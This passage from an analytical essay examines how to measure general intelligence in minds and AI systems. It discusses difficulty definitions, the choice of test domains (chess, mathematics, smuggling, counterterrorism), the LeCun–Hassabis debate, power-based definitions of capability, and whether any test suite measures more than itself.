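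One agent might do every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it, while another does half the tasks at every level up to 10. Both have a capability of 5. For the first, m is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25), or zero, and its generality is infinite. For the second, m is 25, the spread is 5 and the generality is 0.2. The second agent's generality is lower because it fails at many easy tasks while doing some very hard ones.

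The result depends on the threshold for passing a task. At 70%, the steady agent in the table passes all five tasks and the uneven one passes four. At 80%, the steady agent passes only three, while the uneven one still passes four.

Difficulty also needs a definition. Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, defines it as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing the task, including the steps spent trying out and checking alternatives. One of his examples is a test in which a dolphin chose the panel with fewer dots. The share of people who pass a test shows only how hard it is for people, while this definition could in principle apply to a dolphin, a child and a program. But nobody can count the steps needed to find a good way of smuggling, so testers would have to rely on rough estimates.

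A good score for evenness also reflects only the domains in the test. A calculator would look perfectly even on a test of addition and multiplication.

### Testing on a domain that nobody announced

Developers can prepare a system for any list of domains they know about. In *General intelligence test*, Armstrong suggests defining a general intelligence as one that "doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment". The tester would choose a problem outside the system's known area of competence and reveal nothing about it beforehand. Armstrong would even let the tester change the rules or cheat, because a good result is stronger evidence of general intelligence when there are fewer limits on what might come up.

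Commenters asked what "stupidly" meant. One suggested it meant failing to achieve a substantial part of the system's goals. Another pointed out that people fail at new tasks as ordinary as finding a typo in a web page's code. Armstrong accepted that humans are stupid in many domains and treated general intelligence as a matter of degree. This answers the objection, but the test then needs a score and a human comparison, like any other test.

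Armstrong also thought that a system built for language would show strong evidence of general intelligence if it could control a mechanical arm well enough to catch a ball. A commenter replied that engineers could attach a separate ball-catching program. The response was that it matters where a skill came from, and that only skills the system developed without such additions would settle the question. The commenter objected that people also rely on specialised machinery, including for vision. Armstrong conceded that the criteria were unfair to AI and that he couldn't think of a test that would reliably pass general systems and fail narrow ones.

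Finding a domain that is new to the models has also become harder, because language models are trained on so much text that outsiders often can't tell what their training covered. Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the general factor, but nobody outside the AI companies knows what is unusual for their models.

One surprise domain is also too few. With the variances used earlier, a single domain has a reliability of 0.2, so a second surprise domain would rank a pair of minds in the opposite order 44% of the time. A tester could instead write a long secret list, wait until the developers have finished their systems, and then draw twelve domains at random, which would raise the reliability to 0.75. Each draw would use up part of the list, since developers could train for those domains afterwards, and the tester would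 still have to decide which domains to put on the list.

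## What could make a set of domains reasonable

Even a tester who keeps the list of domains secret needs a reason to include chess and leave out knitting. The list could cover what humans can do, what a stated purpose requires, or what gives an agent power over the world. Some people think no list is right, because there is nothing general to measure. The table applies these four views to the example domains, with hiring customs officers as the stated purpose.

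| View | Chess | Mathematics | Drug smuggling | Counterterrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What humans can do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the purpose requires | No | Only arithmetic | Yes, because officers have to anticipate it | In part |
| What gives power | No | Yes, through science and engineering | Yes | Yes |
| No list is right | As a separate skill | As a separate skill | As a separate skill | As a separate skill |

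### What humans can do

Humans are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, which is the main reason for using them as the standard. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". "Almost all" means that a general intelligence can fail at some of these tasks. Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one, for example that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. They conclude that some current AI systems also have general intelligence.

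The human standard is also practical because testers can have people do the tasks, which shows that the tasks are possible and what a good result looks like.

But "can do" could mean what typical adults can do or what at least one human can do. The first meaning excludes the harder parts of all four domains, since most adults can't prove a new theorem or run a smuggling network. The second includes all four domains, along with harpsichord making and thousands of other activities.

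"Cognitive" is ambiguous too. Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias, since people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story finds their objection puzzling because their own definition is anthropocentric. He seems to be right. If controlling a body counts as a cognitive task, the alien may not meet the definition. If it doesn't count, the definition needs a reason for excluding it that isn't based on what humans do.

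Other critics object to judging minds by performance alone. Marcus argues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on tasks isn't enough to show general intelligence, and that the claim by Chen and colleagues depends on redefining AGI. Tim Maudlin makes a related point on Daily Nous, that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. These objections therefore give no reason to prefer one list of domains to another.

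Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel ask in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* why apes shouldn't be the standard rather than humans, since apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. A standard based on dolphins would count against humans because they can't communicate by echolocation. Yudkowsky writes in *General intelligence* that a mind could be general and still be weaker than a human. It might learn a huge variety of domains but lack the abilities that humans evolved for throwing stones or outwitting one another. Such a mind might learn mathematics quite well but be hopeless at smuggling, and a list of domains based on human abilities would count that weakness as a lack of generality.

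### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence, calling it "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Yet two months earlier, one of the best-known AI researchers had publicly defended almost the same view.

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He said humans "suck" at chess because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general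 intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men.

Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but he took generality to be about what a system could learn in principle. He called human brains and large AI models "approximate Turing Machines", after the idealised computer that can run any program, and said that such a system could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Magnus Carlsen may not play chess perfectly, but Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game at all.

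LeCun judges humans on playing board games, while Hassabis judges them on inventing board games, a different domain in which Stockfish would score zero. They don't disagree about how well people play chess, so part of their dispute is about which domains to count.

The comparison with Turing machines is less convincing. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory and time could run any program, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. Learning is harder than running a program because the learner has to find the program first. Allowing unlimited time also hides the differences between minds that a test is supposed to detect.

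In a talk reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, LeCun also argued that humans seem general to themselves because the only problems they can imagine are the ones they can imagine. That premise is true by definition, but people have discovered many of their own weaknesses. They know that they are bad at multiplying long numbers and navigating by sonar, and they have built machines to do both.

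Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, their limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but nearly all possible problems are the patternless ones, which matter only if every possible problem gets equal weight. Doing badly at them doesn't make humans narrow in any way a tester has reason to care about.

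Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument from limited resources. If a system has a fixed amount of energy and computing power, every extra task leaves less for the others, and learning one task can interfere with another. They therefore doubt that an AI built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would predict the structures as well as a specialist. This seems a good reason to build specialists, though not always. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a variant of the program that mastered Go broke records in chess, even though programmers had been building specialised chess programs for decades. But advice on how to build AI doesn't settle which tasks a measure should include.

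Goldfeder and colleagues define *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as the ability to learn to beat humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They propose measuring it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. The definition covers all four example domains, whether or not they are lawful or useful, because only the tasks humans can't do have to be useful. However, the paper's abstract restricts the human tasks to "anything important", which might exclude chess.

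Measuring how fast systems learn still requires weighting the domains. Suppose one system takes 2 days to become good at chess and 20 days to become good at customs inspection, while another takes 10 days and 8 days. With equal weights, the first system is slower on average, 11 days to 9, but it is faster if chess gets more than 60% of the weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. Their own definition refers to any task humans can do, so it has the same problem.

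They leave open what makes a task useful, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possibilities, and say that the answer hardly affects their argument. That may be true of their case for specialisation, but anyone who wants to use their measure has to decide which tasks count as useful.

### What a stated purpose requires

One way to justify a set of domains is by the purpose of the measure. A customs service that wants to catch smugglers has reason to test knowledge of hiding places but not chess. It can then check its choice by seeing whether the officers or systems with the best scores later find the most drugs in trials with planted packages. A list meant to represent intelligence in general can't be checked this way.

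A test that seems to measure intelligence can be a poor guide to which model suits a particular purpose. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared language models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people choose between models' answers. People didn't reliably prefer the models that did better on the puzzles. A company that wanted a popular chatbot therefore shouldn't choose one by its puzzle score, though the puzzles could still be a good test of learning.

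A measure designed for one purpose can still be a measure of general intelligence, because some purposes call for breadth when nobody knows which tasks will come up. Suppose a customs service is choosing between two inspection systems. A specialised system catches 90% of smuggled packages hidden by known methods and 10% of those hidden by new ones, while a more adaptable system catches 70% and 60%. The adaptable system catches more in total if new methods account for more than about 29% of the packages. The customs service therefore has to estimate how quickly smugglers change their methods, which is a difficult empirical question, but one that evidence can help to answer.

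A purpose can also be too vague to be much help in choosing tasks. A company that wants an assistant able to do "whatever the staff might ask" would do better to record what its staff ask for. Another company's record would give a different list of tasks and perhaps a different ranking of assistants, which is a problem only for someone who wants one ranking for everybody. The occupations in GDPval and the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were also chosen for a purpose, but people often cite the results without mentioning it.

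### What gives an agent power

People who worry about dangerous AI want to find out which systems could take control from humans. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines that danger. Its definition of advanced capability, reproduced in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), covers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world". Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military and political strategy.

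Chess doesn't qualify because winning at it has little effect beyond the game, but mathematics does because engineering and code-breaking depend on it. The two practical domains both require strategy and manipulating other people, and successful smuggling also brings in money, which can buy weapons or bribe officials.

Whether an activity is legal doesn't matter under this standard. If a tester left out smuggling because it is a crime, mind A would average 70 on the other three domains and mind B about 57. If the tester instead left out chess because it gives no power, A would average 45 and B about 63. Leaving out crimes may be sensible when choosing an employee, but it would make B look less dangerous than it is.

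Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an article from an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, gives the best argument for this standard. If a program is building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures most of the star's energy, what the program is doing matters regardless of whether anyone defines it as intelligent.

This argument also shows how power differs from generality. According to the same article, an AI that could design proteins and use them to develop molecular machines would have potentially decisive power "regardless of its other cognitive performance levels". Such an AI might be unable to hold a conversation, so it would be odd to rank it above a well-rounded but harmless system in general intelligence, even though that ranking would be right for danger.

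How much power a skill gives also depends on the circumstances. Carlsmith's definition refers to today's world, and the list would have been different in a century when skill at breeding war horses helped win battles. A skill gives less power when everyone else has it, so a system's score could fall because other people's systems improved, even if its own abilities stayed the same.

### Can a measure be fair to other minds and still recognise engineers?

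In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky sets out requirements for a good definition of intelligence, two of which directly affect the choice of domains. The definition should not be parochial to humans, and it should give a very high score to something that can build a Dyson sphere or invent nanotechnology, but not to a mind that would fail to make a simple wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

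He illustrates the problem with a parochial measure by imagining the Wright brothers judging their aircraft by a "Fly-Q" test, which is based on the average pigeon and gives marks for wingspan and manoeuvrability. A modern airliner would lose marks for being unable to land on a branch, although it can carry hundreds of people across an ocean.

A list of human tasks could fail both requirements. It is parochial, and if its hardest task is building a bridge, an excellent civil engineer and a builder of Dyson spheres might both get full marks. Universal intelligence is much less parochial, but it gives almost no weight to building things, because environments with tools, materials and weather take so long to describe.

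Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that attempts to escape the human point of view will either fail or produce many different lists of domains, all equally plausible and all arbitrary. Yudkowsky's wording gives their view some support, because he wants the definition of general intelligence to stay fairly close to "that impressive thingy we humans sometimes do".

A partial solution is to define domains by results and allow any method. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* observes that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but humans have flown faster and gone deeper in metal vehicles. Speed in the air and depth in the sea are the falcon's and the whale's specialities, so choosing them doesn't favour humans. But humans did better by using machines that took many people generations to develop, so the comparison is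 between a species with all its technology and a single animal.

Capturing a star's energy would also be useful to agents that don't share human tastes, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, whether it's curing diseases or counting grains of sand. Building a wagon is a more human-specific task, since a mind that lived in the sea would have no use for one, but a tester could instead ask for any device that moves a load too heavy for its builder to carry.

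Both requirements therefore seem possible to meet, at least for comparing minds that differ enormously. A list of such results would put a human above a beaver, and a builder of Dyson spheres above both. It would not help compare minds A and B, since probably both could build a wagon and neither could build a Dyson sphere.

### Does every test measure only itself?

*Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* suggests replacing "intelligence" with "performance". If a friend boasted about a top score on a "general performance test", you would ask whether it involved painting, mathematics, video games or something else. The essay models a population whose abilities at different tasks are unrelated. The more tasks the test includes, the closer people's average scores become. With 10,000 tasks, the differences between people shrink to about a hundredth of their size on a single task.

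This depends on the tasks being unrelated. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.5, the differences between people's averages would never fall below 71% of their size on one task, however many tasks the tester added. The essay also includes a version in which each task correlates at 0.99 with the next one on the list. But if nothing else connects the tasks, two that are 500 places apart correlate at less than 0.01. Human test scores don't follow this pattern, since even very different mental tests correlate. The model's warning applies better to comparisons between different kinds of minds, whose abilities may be unrelated.

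Barack and Jaegle (2022) raise a deeper objection in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its surroundings. They imagine a man with Alzheimer's disease who can slowly find his way to a museum in Manhattan because the streets form a grid. He would do much better with a notebook of directions, and he would be lost in a forest without his phone. How well he navigates depends on the notebook and the streets as well as on his brain.

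They also compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes, with George, who makes tools in the year 3000 by pushing buttons. George makes far better tools and would do better on a modern intelligence test, but a test of the skills needed in Fred's world would favour Fred. Imagining both growing up in George's world would not settle the comparison either, because Fred's success came partly from his family's status and his willingness to obey a master for years, which might not help him there.

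Barack and Jaegle conclude that no test measures general intelligence. They argue that a suite of tasks "in fact defines a specific task", which is to get a high score on that suite, even if the suite looks like a model of generality. They say the same about Legg and Hutter's weighted infinite set of environments. On this view, an agent that scores well on a test of chess, mathematics, smuggling and counterterrorism has shown only that it is good at a fifth task, the four-domain test itself.

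People who treat a suite as a sample can draw conclusions about more than the tasks in it, just as pollsters question a thousand people to learn about a whole population. If a tester draws 100 tasks at random from a large pool and a system solves 70, the system can probably solve between 61% and 79% of the whole pool.

Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected score on a task drawn from some distribution Q, which gives the probability of each task. Their definition doesn't assume a fixed set of core tasks or a hidden quantity called intelligence. They also extend results from learning theory to show that the margin of error in a guarantee about a model's performance on new tasks shrinks by a factor of roughly √n when the guarantee is based on n tasks. With 16 tasks, the margin is about a quarter as wide as with one. The guarantee applies only to new tasks drawn from the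 same distribution.

Barack and Jaegle could reply that the distribution Q is just as specific as the suite. Dhar and colleagues illustrate their definition with robots that play handball, badminton and polo. A robot that is excellent at the first two but poor at polo could rank above or below a steady all-rounder, depending on the probability of polo under Q. Q therefore weights the domains, and sampling from it more carefully doesn't show that the weights are right.

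The sampling argument therefore shows that a suite can measure more than performance on its own tasks, but it doesn't provide a neutral pool of tasks to sample from. Barack and Jaegle don't object to comparing agents under a stated weighting. They accept that researchers can design a suite to resemble the conditions people care about, and that a score on one set of tasks may predict performance on another. But nothing guarantees that it will, so a tester who wants to apply a result from board games to customs work has to test the same systems on both.
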